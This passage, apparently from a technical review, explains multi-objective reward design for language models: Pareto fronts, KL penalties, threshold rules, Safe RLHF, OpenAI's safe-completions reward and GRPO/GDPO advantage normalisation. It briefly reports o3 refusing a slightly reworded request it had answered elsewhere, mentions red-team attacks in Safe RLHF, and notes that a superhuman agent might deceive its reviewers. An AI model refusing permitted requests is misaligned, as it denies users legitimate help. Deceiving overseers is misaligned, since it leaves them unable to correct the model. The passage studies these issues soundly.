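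Li and colleagues later showed that, for discounted rewards, the front lies on the boundary of a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Neighbouring corners nearly always correspond to policies that differ in a single state. Luo and Pappas (2026) proved a similar result for long-run averages in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. They also proved that with $K$ objectives, a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies is enough to maximise any utility function that assigns a policy a higher value than those it dominates.

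To mix two policies that differ in one state, the agent needs to randomise only in that state, but the odds may need adjusting for how often each policy visits it. Suppose the first policy spends 30% of its time there and the second 10%. By Luo and Pappas's formula, the agent gets results halfway between the two if it takes the first policy's action with probability $0.3/(0.3+0.1)$, or 75%, each time it reaches that state.

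A particular mixture can be optimal for some weights and still be hard to find by choosing weights, because, as Lu and colleagues point out, almost all weights lead to a corner. The mixtures between D and B are best only at exactly $w = 3/8$, where D, B and every mixture of the two score 6.75. A learning algorithm given that weight could return any of them, and with the slightest change in the weight it would return a corner. With two objectives, engineers can find the corners and join neighbours with straight lines, but Li and colleagues note that joining them is much harder with three. Their algorithm uses a weighted sum only once, to find a starting corner, and then explores the front by examining policies that differ in one state.

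### Penalties that turn jumps into slopes

Language-model training often adds something that changes this picture. Developers start from a reference model and subtract a penalty when the new model's behaviour moves away from it. For one prompt, let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives response $y$, and let $r_{\mathbf{w}}(y)$ be the weighted sum of that response's rewards. Training then tries to maximise

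$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r_{\mathbf{w}}(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r_{\mathbf{w}}(y)/\beta\big)}{Z}$$

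where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for $r_{\mathbf{w}}(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes $\beta\ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Now treat A to D as four possible responses with the same rewards as before, and suppose that the reference model finds them equally likely. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities and the average safety are as follows:

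| Weight on deliveries | A | B | C | D | Average safety | Safety without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 4.5 | 6 or 2 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 4.2 | 2 |

The policy now changes gradually with the weights instead of jumping. A smaller $\beta$ makes the change steeper, and the jump returns as $\beta$ approaches zero. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) extends this to tasks with many steps. After any finite number of exact updates of this kind, the policy still varies continuously with the weights, provided the starting policy does and gives every action a nonzero probability.

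Smoothness comes with a loss in performance. At $w = 2/3$, the penalised policy averages 8.4 deliveries and a safety score of 4.5, while a mixture of A and B alone could make as many deliveries with a safety score of 5.3. Lu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added a bonus for randomness to the reward, which is equivalent to a penalty with a uniform reference. The bonus made learning faster and steadier on simulated robots, but the largest bonus they tried lowered the final performance in a test with a one-legged hopping robot.

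The formula also shows that the trade-off now depends on the reference probabilities as well as the weights, as if each response earned an extra reward of $\beta\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. At $w = 3/8$ and $\beta = 1$, C becomes the most likely response if the reference model gives it about 1.21 times the probability it gives B and D, and gives A no more than it gives them. A response that no weights would select by themselves can therefore become the most likely one because the reference model gave it a higher probability.

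A positive weight on an objective also does not guarantee that training improves it. If the robot's four responses are equally likely, average safety is 6.1, and training with a weight of one-third on safety lowers it to 4.5. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) relates such losses to the covariance between an objective's reward and the weighted sum. Roughly, a small update improves an objective if responses with a high weighted sum also tend to score well on that objective. This covariance can change during training because the model's responses change. With equal weights, the robot's average safety rises slightly, from 6.13 to 6.15, as $\beta$ falls to 1, then drops towards 6 as $\beta$ shrinks further and the policy concentrates on B.

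Even without jumps, equal steps in the weights don't produce equal steps in the results. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, derive the speed at which the average results move as $w$ changes. With two objectives and a single choice of response, it is

$$v(w) = \frac{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}{\beta}\ \mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}\big(r_1 - r_2\big)$$

The variance is large when the policy divides its probability between responses that make very different trade-offs. For the robot with $\beta = 1$, the results change about twice as fast at $w = 0.5$ as at $w = 0.9$. Evenly spaced weights would therefore leave wide gaps between policies around the middle of the range and place them close together near A.

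Jiang and colleagues measured this unevenness in a standard submarine-and-treasure test. With sixteen evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring results was about 17 times the smallest. Using the estimated speed to choose the weights reduced the ratio to about 1.5. When they trained a small language model to write summaries that were both good and faithful to the source, the ratio fell from about 6 to 3, but it varied so much between batches that the drop is weak evidence. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

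## Thresholds, priority orders and other non-linear rules

The manager who wants as many deliveries as possible with a safety score of at least 7 chooses C, which no weighted sum selects from the fixed policies. Her rule is non-linear because an extra point of safety matters a lot to her below 7 and not at all above it, whereas a weighted sum gives every point of safety the same weight. People often state their wishes as rules like this. Such rules are harder to train on than weighted sums, and the best policy under them can depend on whether the user cares about averages or single runs.

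### Thresholds and Lagrange multipliers

A threshold rule maximises one objective and sets a minimum $c$ for another:

$$\max_{\pi}\ V_1^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_2^{\pi} \ge c$$

Let $V_1$ be deliveries, $V_2$ safety and $c = 7$. Among the fixed policies, only C and D meet this minimum, and C makes more deliveries. If the robot may choose at random each morning, it does better by choosing B with probability 2/3 and D with probability 1/3. This mixture averages 6.33 deliveries and a safety score of 7, but it falls below the minimum on about two shifts in three, because B scores only 6.

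Engineers often solve such problems with a Lagrange multiplier, a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on each point of safety. The agent maximises

$$V_1^{\pi} + \lambda\,(V_2^{\pi} - c)$$

while the algorithm adjusts the price. It raises $\lambda$ when safety is below the minimum and lowers it when safety is above. At any given moment this is a weighted sum, so it misses C for the same reason that other weighted sums do. At $\lambda = 5/3$, which corresponds to a weight of 3/8 on deliveries, B and D both score 18 (leaving out the constant $\lambda c$) and C scores 17.5. If the price is slightly lower, the agent follows B, safety is too low, and the price rises. If it is slightly higher, the agent follows D, safety is more than sufficient, and the price falls. The agent alternates between B and D and never tries C.

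B misses the minimum by one point and D exceeds it by two. If each adjustment is proportional to the gap, two rounds of B balance one round of D, so the agent follows B about two-thirds of the time. Averaged over the rounds, this is the best random mixture. But an engineer who stops training and deploys the current policy gets either B, which breaks the minimum, or D, which makes only three deliveries.

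A KL penalty, as used in language-model training, can stop the alternation because it makes the policy change smoothly with the weight on safety. Suppose again that A to D are four responses to which the reference model assigns equal probability, and that $\beta = 1$. The weight can then settle at about 1.41, where the model produces B 53% of the time, D 24%, C 22% and A 1%. Average safety is 7, as required, but more than half of the responses the model produces score below 7.

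Another remedy is to penalize safety below the minimum at a fixed rate and give no credit for safety above it. If the engineers subtract $k$ deliveries for each point of safety below 7, B scores $8-k$, A scores $10-5k$, and C still scores 5. Any $k$ above 3 makes C the best fixed policy. But the engineers have to choose $k$ in advance, and with $k = 2$ they would get B.

### Priority orders

Some users want one objective to come first whatever happens to the others. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) formally defines the better of two policies under this rule as the one that scores higher on the first objective, in order of priority, where they differ. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic because dictionaries order words by the first letter where they differ. The robot follows D if safety comes first and A if deliveries do.

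A strict priority order gives the second objective very little influence, since it only breaks exact ties. A policy with ten deliveries and a safety score of 8.9 would still lose to D, for example. Among the robot's policies, only B and E have equal safety. Estimated scores almost never tie exactly, so in practice engineers may be ignoring every objective but the first.

A threshold makes a priority order less extreme. Under "safety at least 5, then deliveries", the robot follows B, which makes the most deliveries of the four policies that qualify. Skalse and Abate's version of this rule uses the first objective to rank policies below the minimum, and the second to rank policies that meet it. With a minimum of 7, the robot's policies rank C, D, then B and E tied, then A. The tie is a defect because B dominates E. Using deliveries to break ties fixes it.

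Skalse and Abate also define a rule that counts how many minimums each policy meets. With a minimum of 5 on each objective, B and C meet both, and A, D and E each meet one. A falls three points short on safety and E falls only one point short on deliveries, but the rule treats them alike. Language model developers sometimes approximate a priority order by giving the model a reward that is easier to earn only when it has earned a harder one.

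### Distance from an ideal point

Another family of rules starts from an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$, which combines the best value that any policy achieves on each objective. For the robot it is (10, 9). No single policy reaches it, so the rule chooses the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_i\ w_i\,\big(z_i - V_i^{\pi}\big)$$

This quantity is the weighted Chebyshev distance. With weights of 0.2 on deliveries and 0.8 on safety, it is 5.6 for A, 2.4 for B, 1.2 for C and 1.4 for D, so the rule selects C. It selects C for any weight on deliveries between about 0.18 and 0.375. Below that range it selects D, and above it B and then A as the weight increases. The rule can select C because it counts only the largest shortfall. This favours a policy that falls moderately short on both objectives over one that falls far short on either.

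The result depends on the choice of distance. If the engineers add up the weighted shortfalls instead, D's total is 1.4 and C's is 2.2, so D wins. This total is a weighted sum in another form.

The Chebyshev rule can tie a policy with one that dominates it. At these weights, E is as far from the ideal as B because both fall short on safety by the same amount. Adding a small weighted sum to the distance breaks such ties in favour of the dominating policy. The ideal point also depends on which policies the engineers consider. If they drop A, the policy farthest from the ideal, the ideal becomes (8, 9) and the winner changes to D, at a distance of 1 compared with 1.2 for C.

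### Utility of the average and average utility

With a non-linear utility function, the result depends on when the user applies it. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the vector of total rewards from one run. A user who cares about long-run averages evaluates a policy by the first expression below, and a user who cares about each run evaluates it by the second:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]\big) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R})\big]$$

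Hayes and colleagues call the utility of the average scores "scalarised expected returns" and the average utility "expected scalarised returns". Suppose the user's utility is the lower of the robot's two scores. The mixture that uses B on 40% of mornings and D on 60% averages (5, 7.8), so the utility of its average is 5. But the lower score on a single shift is 6 with B and 3 with D, so the mixture's average utility is 4.2. C gives 5 on both measures because it never varies. A user who judges by averages is therefore indifferent between C and the mixture, while one who judges by single shifts prefers C.

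The best policy can differ too. For the first user, it is a mixture that follows B on three mornings out of four and averages 6.75 on both objectives. For the second user, that mixture is worth 5.25, while following B every day is worth 6.

The right criterion depends on how people experience the results. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a daily commuter might want to balance cost, time and comfort either over a long period or on each trip, and these two aims need different methods.

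Non-linear utility also complicates training, because engineers can no longer replace the reward vector at each step with one number. If the robot earns (1, 0) and then (0, 1), the lower of its two totals is 1, but the lower rewards at each step add up to 0. The best action can also depend on past rewards. As Skalse and Abate point out, an agent meant to raise its lower total has to take into account which total is lower so far. It therefore needs a memory of past rewards, unless designers include the running totals in the state.

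### Safe RLHF: a limit on average harm

Language-model developers have used the threshold rule to balance helpfulness against harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a network called a reward model to predict which ones people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. If people give only one overall preference for each pair, they have to decide whether a detailed answer to a dangerous question is better than a refusal.

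In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers mark each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The crowdworkers then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings.

A model trained only on comparisons produces scores with an arbitrary zero, because adding 10 to every score would not change the preferences it predicts. A threshold needs a meaningful zero, so the team added a term to the cost model's training that pushes its output above zero for answers the crowdworkers marked as harmful and below zero for the rest.

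Ideally, every answer to every prompt would have a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

A larger $d$ requires a lower average cost. Limiting the average is a much weaker requirement than the original, because with $d = 0$, three answers with a cost of −3 can offset one with a cost of 9.

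Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, gives the second update as

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $J_C$ is a running estimate of the left side of the constraint and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. The method also divides the training objective by $1+\lambda$, so at each moment the model trains on a weighted sum with weights $1/(1+\lambda)$ for helpfulness and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ for avoiding harm. Developers still use weights, but they set a limit on harm and let the algorithm search for the weights that satisfy it.

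Dai and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompts. They ran three rounds of data collection and training. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. *BeaverTails* (2023) also reports lower cost scores after Safe RLHF on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. These scores are weaker evidence than human judgements because a cost model assigned them and training aims directly at lowering such scores.

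Later work mostly changes the constraint or how it is enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and requires the constraint to hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two more successors. RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method balances reward against cost while the model generates text, without retraining the model.

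A high-confidence guarantee on average harm makes developers more certain that the average is low, but mild answers can still offset a harmful one. Constraining the whole distribution of harm addresses that problem more directly.

### Safe-completions: helpfulness multiplied by safety

OpenAI has used a rule that scores each response separately. Its earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that this earlier approach was fragile. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. It answered one in full and refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously.

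For GPT-5, OpenAI trained on the content of the response instead. The model first learned from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, each between 0 and 1. A response that clearly or severely violates OpenAI's policy gets $s = 0$, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. A minor or borderline violation gets a value in between. The helpfulness score counts useful alternatives as well as doing what the user asked, so a refusal that offers alternatives can earn more than a bare one.

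For the robot, multiplying deliveries by safety gives 20 for A, 48 for B, 37.5 for C, 27 for D and 24 for E, so B wins. Changing the units doesn't affect this ranking, though it can affect the ranking from a weighted sum. Reporting safety on a scale from 0 to 100, for example, would multiply every product by 10. Moving the zero point can change which policy wins. If the engineers counted only the safety points above 5, the products would be 8 for B, 12.5 for C and 12 for D, and C would win.

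Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to safety constraints. The product strictly enforces those constraints only when $s$ is zero. A fully helpful response with a borderline violation, at $s = 0.5$, earns 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 earned by a fully safe response with a helpfulness of 0.4. Training would favour the borderline response, which a strict threshold at $s = 1$ would rule out. How often this happens depends on how harshly the safety model scores borderline cases.

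For a controlled comparison, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses per prompt, and had a reasoning model grade the responses.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, whose answers can have both legitimate and harmful uses. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Among the safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses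 as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Share judged safe | Share judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled: safe-completion training | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

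The results favour safe-completions over refusals, but they provide little evidence about the effect of multiplying the two scores. The controlled comparison changed the example replies as well as the reward, and it included no model trained on the sum of the same scores. The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts also partly reflects the grading scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a reply with concrete alternatives a 3 out of 4. OpenAI ran the study on its own models, so independent replication would be valuable. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that moves beyond bare refusals, and its own method keeps the decision to refuse but makes the refusal more constructive.

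### Is one scalar reward enough?

These rules matter for a dispute about whether a single reward could in principle express any goal. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that maximising a reward could account for all the abilities associated with intelligence. In one example, an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects might learn to navigate, use tools, persuade people and found a company. They meant a scalar reward, which is one number at each step, and considered it general enough to represent weighted objectives and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

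Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that scalar reward is the special case, since it is a vector of length one. They argue that weighted sums miss some policies and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. They also argue from biology that evolution selects for reproduction, but animals respond to hunger, thirst, pain and social contact, and the value the brain assigns to food rises with hunger. The last point is weaker than it looks, because a scalar reward can also depend on the state, including the animal's hunger. Evolution might even support the other side, since selection for one outcome produced creatures with many motives. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial agent might likewise develop several internal rewards from one external reward, but they think it more practical to build them in.

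The claim about lexicographic orders depends on which policies are available. For the robot's five fixed policies, putting safety first gives the order D, C, B, E, A, and so does a weighted sum with any positive weight below 1/3 on deliveries. The two rules can disagree if the robot can also mix policies. Following E on 99.9% of mornings and D on the rest is slightly safer than B, so the lexicographic order ranks this mixture above B, although it makes half as many deliveries. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.01 on deliveries ranks B higher. A small enough weight ranks this pair in the lexicographic order, but for any positive weight there is another pair that the weighted sum ranks in the opposite order.

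A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate prove that if such a reward ranks all policies exactly as a multi-objective rule does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Apart from degenerate cases, no Markov reward can therefore reproduce the policy rankings given by priority orders, thresholds or the rule that maximises the worst objective.

The result concerns the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. Designers can always make a chosen deterministic policy optimal by rewarding the agent for doing what that policy does. They could train the robot to follow C this way, but only if they already knew they wanted C. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

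Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from a set of acceptable policies and ask whether a single reward can make all of them better than every other policy. Sometimes none can. Suppose an agent visits two states equally often whatever it does, and must take action 1 in one of them and action 2 in the other, in either order. Let $V_{12}$ be the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Each state contributes separately to the total, so

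$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both be better than the two unacceptable ones. Two rewards and a non-linear rule can separate them. If each action earns its own reward, an acceptable policy gets one of each, while an unacceptable policy gets two of one and none of the other. Ranking policies by the lower of their two totals then puts the acceptable ones first. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also finds that a non-linear function of Markov rewards can express this ranking when a single Markov reward cannot.

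Such cases are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly with four states and three actions, and nearly every setting produced some sets that no reward could express. Fewer sets were expressible when the policies within them differed more from one another. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports when none does, but it requires a full description of the environment.

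*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives five conditions on a person's preferences that are together necessary and sufficient for one Markov reward to represent them. The preferences must rank every pair of options, contain no cycles, and satisfy independence, continuity and a condition on how delays affect value.

Independence requires that if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option leaves the preference unchanged. A threshold on average safety can violate this. With a minimum of 7, the robot's manager prefers C to B because B falls below the minimum. If she mixes each equally with D, the mixture with C averages (4, 8.25) and the mixture with B averages (5.5, 7.5). Both mixtures meet the minimum, so she now prefers the one with B, which makes more deliveries.

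Applying the minimum to each shift avoids this reversal but violates continuity. The manager prefers C to D and rejects B outright. Continuity requires some gamble between C and B that she finds as good as D. No such gamble exists, because any chance of B, however small, is unacceptable to her, and a gamble with no chance of B is just C.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their account of a goal, whereas Vamplew and colleagues would conclude that scalar rewards don't always fit people's goals. Which reading is right depends on whether people's preferences ought to satisfy the conditions, and mathematics can't settle that. There is a reasonable case that they should when the rule is an absolute ban. A manager who would refuse two extra deliveries a day to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a shift with a safety score of 6 probably shouldn't send the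 robot out at all. The case against average limits is less clear, because a regulator who limits a factory's average emissions is not obviously irrational.

Much of the disagreement disappears when users care about each run. Average per-run utility always satisfies independence, because the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts. For the same reason, it satisfies continuity as long as utility is an ordinary finite number. One number at the end of each run is then enough, provided that the state records everything the number depends on. Without that record, it may not be. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, a Markov reward can't match the curved utility functions economists use for risk aversion on every possible sequence of states and actions. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached by only one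 path. Text generation has this shape because the state contains every word so far. OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety is therefore an ordinary scalar reward, even though it is non-linear, but Safe RLHF's limit on average cost cannot in general be written as one.

Even when a suitable scalar reward exists, Vamplew and colleagues expect that specifying several rewards will usually be easier than finding one number that captures everything. Separate rewards also let an agent learn about objectives that have little influence on its current behaviour, so it can adapt quickly when priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues consider unrestricted maximisation of a single reward inherently dangerous, and compare the pebble collector to the hypothetical AI that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They propose instead that people review what an agent does and then adjust the trade-off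 or the objectives. They concede that a superhuman agent might deceive its reviewers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow.

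## Training one policy on several rewards

Once a developer has chosen a rule for combining rewards, an algorithm uses the scores to update the model. With language models, it usually compares a few sampled answers to the same prompt. If it adds up the rewards before comparing the answers, it loses some of the information in the individual rewards. If it compares the answers on each reward separately, the trade-off between rewards depends partly on which answers the model happened to produce.

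### How GRPO works

Training moves the model's parameters along the gradient, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive a formula for it. If $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)\big]$$

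An algorithm can estimate the right-hand side by sampling answers and making each one more likely in proportion to its reward. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the average result, because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, but it can make the estimate much less noisy. An answer's advantage is its reward minus a typical reward, so it is positive for an answer that is better than usual and negative for a worse one.

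Older methods train a second network to predict the typical reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024, uses the model's other answers to the same prompt instead. The model writes a group of answers, often between 4 and 16. The algorithm adds up the weighted rewards of answer $j$ to get a total $R_j$, and then standardises the totals within the group:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}$$

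Here sd is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the totals spread around their mean. In the last step, the algorithm makes every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative one. Once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion, a cap removes the incentive to move it further.

The division can cancel out a reward's weight. Suppose the rewards are for correctness and brevity, and every answer in a group is wrong. Only brevity varies, so its weight multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction and has no effect on the result. A brevity weight of 0.25 then has the same effect on that group as a weight of 1.

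### What the sum hides

Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, illustrate the loss of information with two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If the answers' total rewards are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap between them and their standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. Totals of 1 and 2 also give the same advantages. When the other answer earns neither reward, an answer that earns both is therefore reinforced no more strongly than an answer that earns one.

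In larger groups, the sizes of the gaps between totals matter more, but answers with equal totals still get equal advantages. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves this in general and describes GRPO as discarding information about the trade-off between rewards.

Some of these ties may not be mistakes. If the developer wants the two rewards weighted equally, an answer that earns only the first is as good as one that earns only the second, and an algorithm that prefers either answer departs from the stated utility function. The case against GRPO is stronger for totals of 0 and 2, where GRPO understates a difference that the weights imply.

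### Standardising each reward first

Liu and colleagues' alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), reverses two of the steps. It standardises each reward within the group and adds up the results afterwards:

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{ij} - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_i)}$$

The last step standardises these sums across the whole batch of prompts. Their mean is already zero, so this only rescales them, which keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards. The published code, on NVIDIA's *DLER GDPO* project page, follows the formula and applies the weights after standardising each reward, so the weights no longer cancel when only one reward varies.

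With GDPO, totals of 0 and 1 in the two-answer example still give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 before the rescaling, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41, so the larger difference is no longer understated.

GDPO doesn't always break ties. Suppose three answers earn (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. GDPO does too when the rewards have equal weights, because the advantages from the first reward (0.58, 0.58 and −1.15) cancel those from the second (−0.58, −0.58 and 1.15). The January 2026 version of the GDPO paper nevertheless presents this as a case in which GDPO yields non-zero advantages. Unequal weights would break the tie under both methods.

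The general-reader summary published with the version at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 has a similar problem. In it, Liu and colleagues note that GRPO can give the same score to an accurate but wordy answer and a brief but wrong one. If those are the only two answers in the group, GDPO also scores them identically. With rewards of 0 or 1 and equal weights, GDPO separates such answers only if one reward varies more than the other within the group.

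### When the sample sets part of the trade-off

Suppose four answers earn (1, 0, 0, 0) on the first reward and (0, 1, 1, 0) on the second:

| Answer | First reward | Second reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO scores the first answer higher because its success is rarer. That may be useful when the rare success is difficult, but GDPO doesn't measure difficulty. It divides by the standard deviation, which is small when almost no answers succeed and equally small when almost all do. It can therefore score the more common success higher. If three answers out of four earn the first reward and two earn the second, an answer with only the first reward gets −0.37 and an answer with only the second gets −0.63.

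In the delivery robot example, how GDPO ranks two policies can depend on what else is in the group. We can treat the robot's policies as sampled answers with the same rewards as before. A and D both have a total reward of 12, so GRPO always ties them at equal weights. In a group of A, B and D, GDPO gives A an advantage of −0.21 and D an advantage of −0.16, so D ranks slightly higher. If C replaces B, A gets −0.02 and D gets −0.06, so the order reverses even though the weights and the rewards of A and D are the same.

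As evidence for GDPO, Liu and colleagues count the distinct advantage values each method can produce and find that GDPO produces far more. Some of the extra values reflect real differences between answers, but others, like those that separate A from D, reflect only the make-up of the group.

A clear benefit of standardising first is that changing a reward's units makes no difference to GDPO, whereas it can reverse the ranking under a weighted sum. *Two is better than one* (2026) tested the order of the steps on a small model with two groups of rewards, keeping the prompts, random seeds and average size of the updates the same. Accuracy stayed at its peak when the researchers standardised each group of rewards before summing, but peaked early and then declined when they summed first. They attribute the difference to the reward with the larger spread, which dominates a plain sum.

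### Experiments with tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first compared the two methods on tool calling, in which a model must choose an external program and supply the right inputs. One reward, between −3 and 3, measured the call's correctness, and another, 0 or 1, checked its format. Averaged over five training runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For a model twice the size, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and correct formatting by 0.6.

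These gains don't show that lost information was the problem. The correctness reward's range is six times as wide as the format reward's, so GDPO also changes their relative weight. Comparing GDPO with a version of GRPO that first put both rewards on the same scale would separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues tried removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, which lets totals of 0 and 2 count for more than totals of 0 and 1, but the smaller model then never learned the format.

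In the mathematics experiments, three models trained on competition problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. With both methods, the smallest model learned the easier length reward first, sacrificing some correctness to reach nearly the full length score within about 100 of the 500 training steps. Correctness then recovered, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

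The smallest model was more accurate with GDPO than with GRPO on all five sets of test problems. For the two larger models, GDPO was more accurate in five of the ten comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all ten.

Moderately lowering the weight on length had little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length to 0.75 and then 0.5. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of overlong answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. This resembles the intervals of weights within which the robot's best policy stays the same, but Liu and colleagues attribute it to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards.

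For GDPO, the standard deviation may partly explain why the weights had little effect. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and only one, a correct one, is too long. At equal weights, the long correct answer has an advantage of −2.8 before rescaling, compared with −0.7 for a short wrong answer. With the length weight halved, the correct answer's advantage is still lower, at −0.91 compared with −0.84. At a length weight of 0.25, it is much higher, at 0.03 compared with −0.91. This can't be the whole explanation, because the weights also had little effect under GRPO, which would rank the correct answer higher at any length weight below 1. The weights cancel in groups where every answer is wrong, which might have contributed, but the training also used a filtering method designed to drop prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong.

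### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is right

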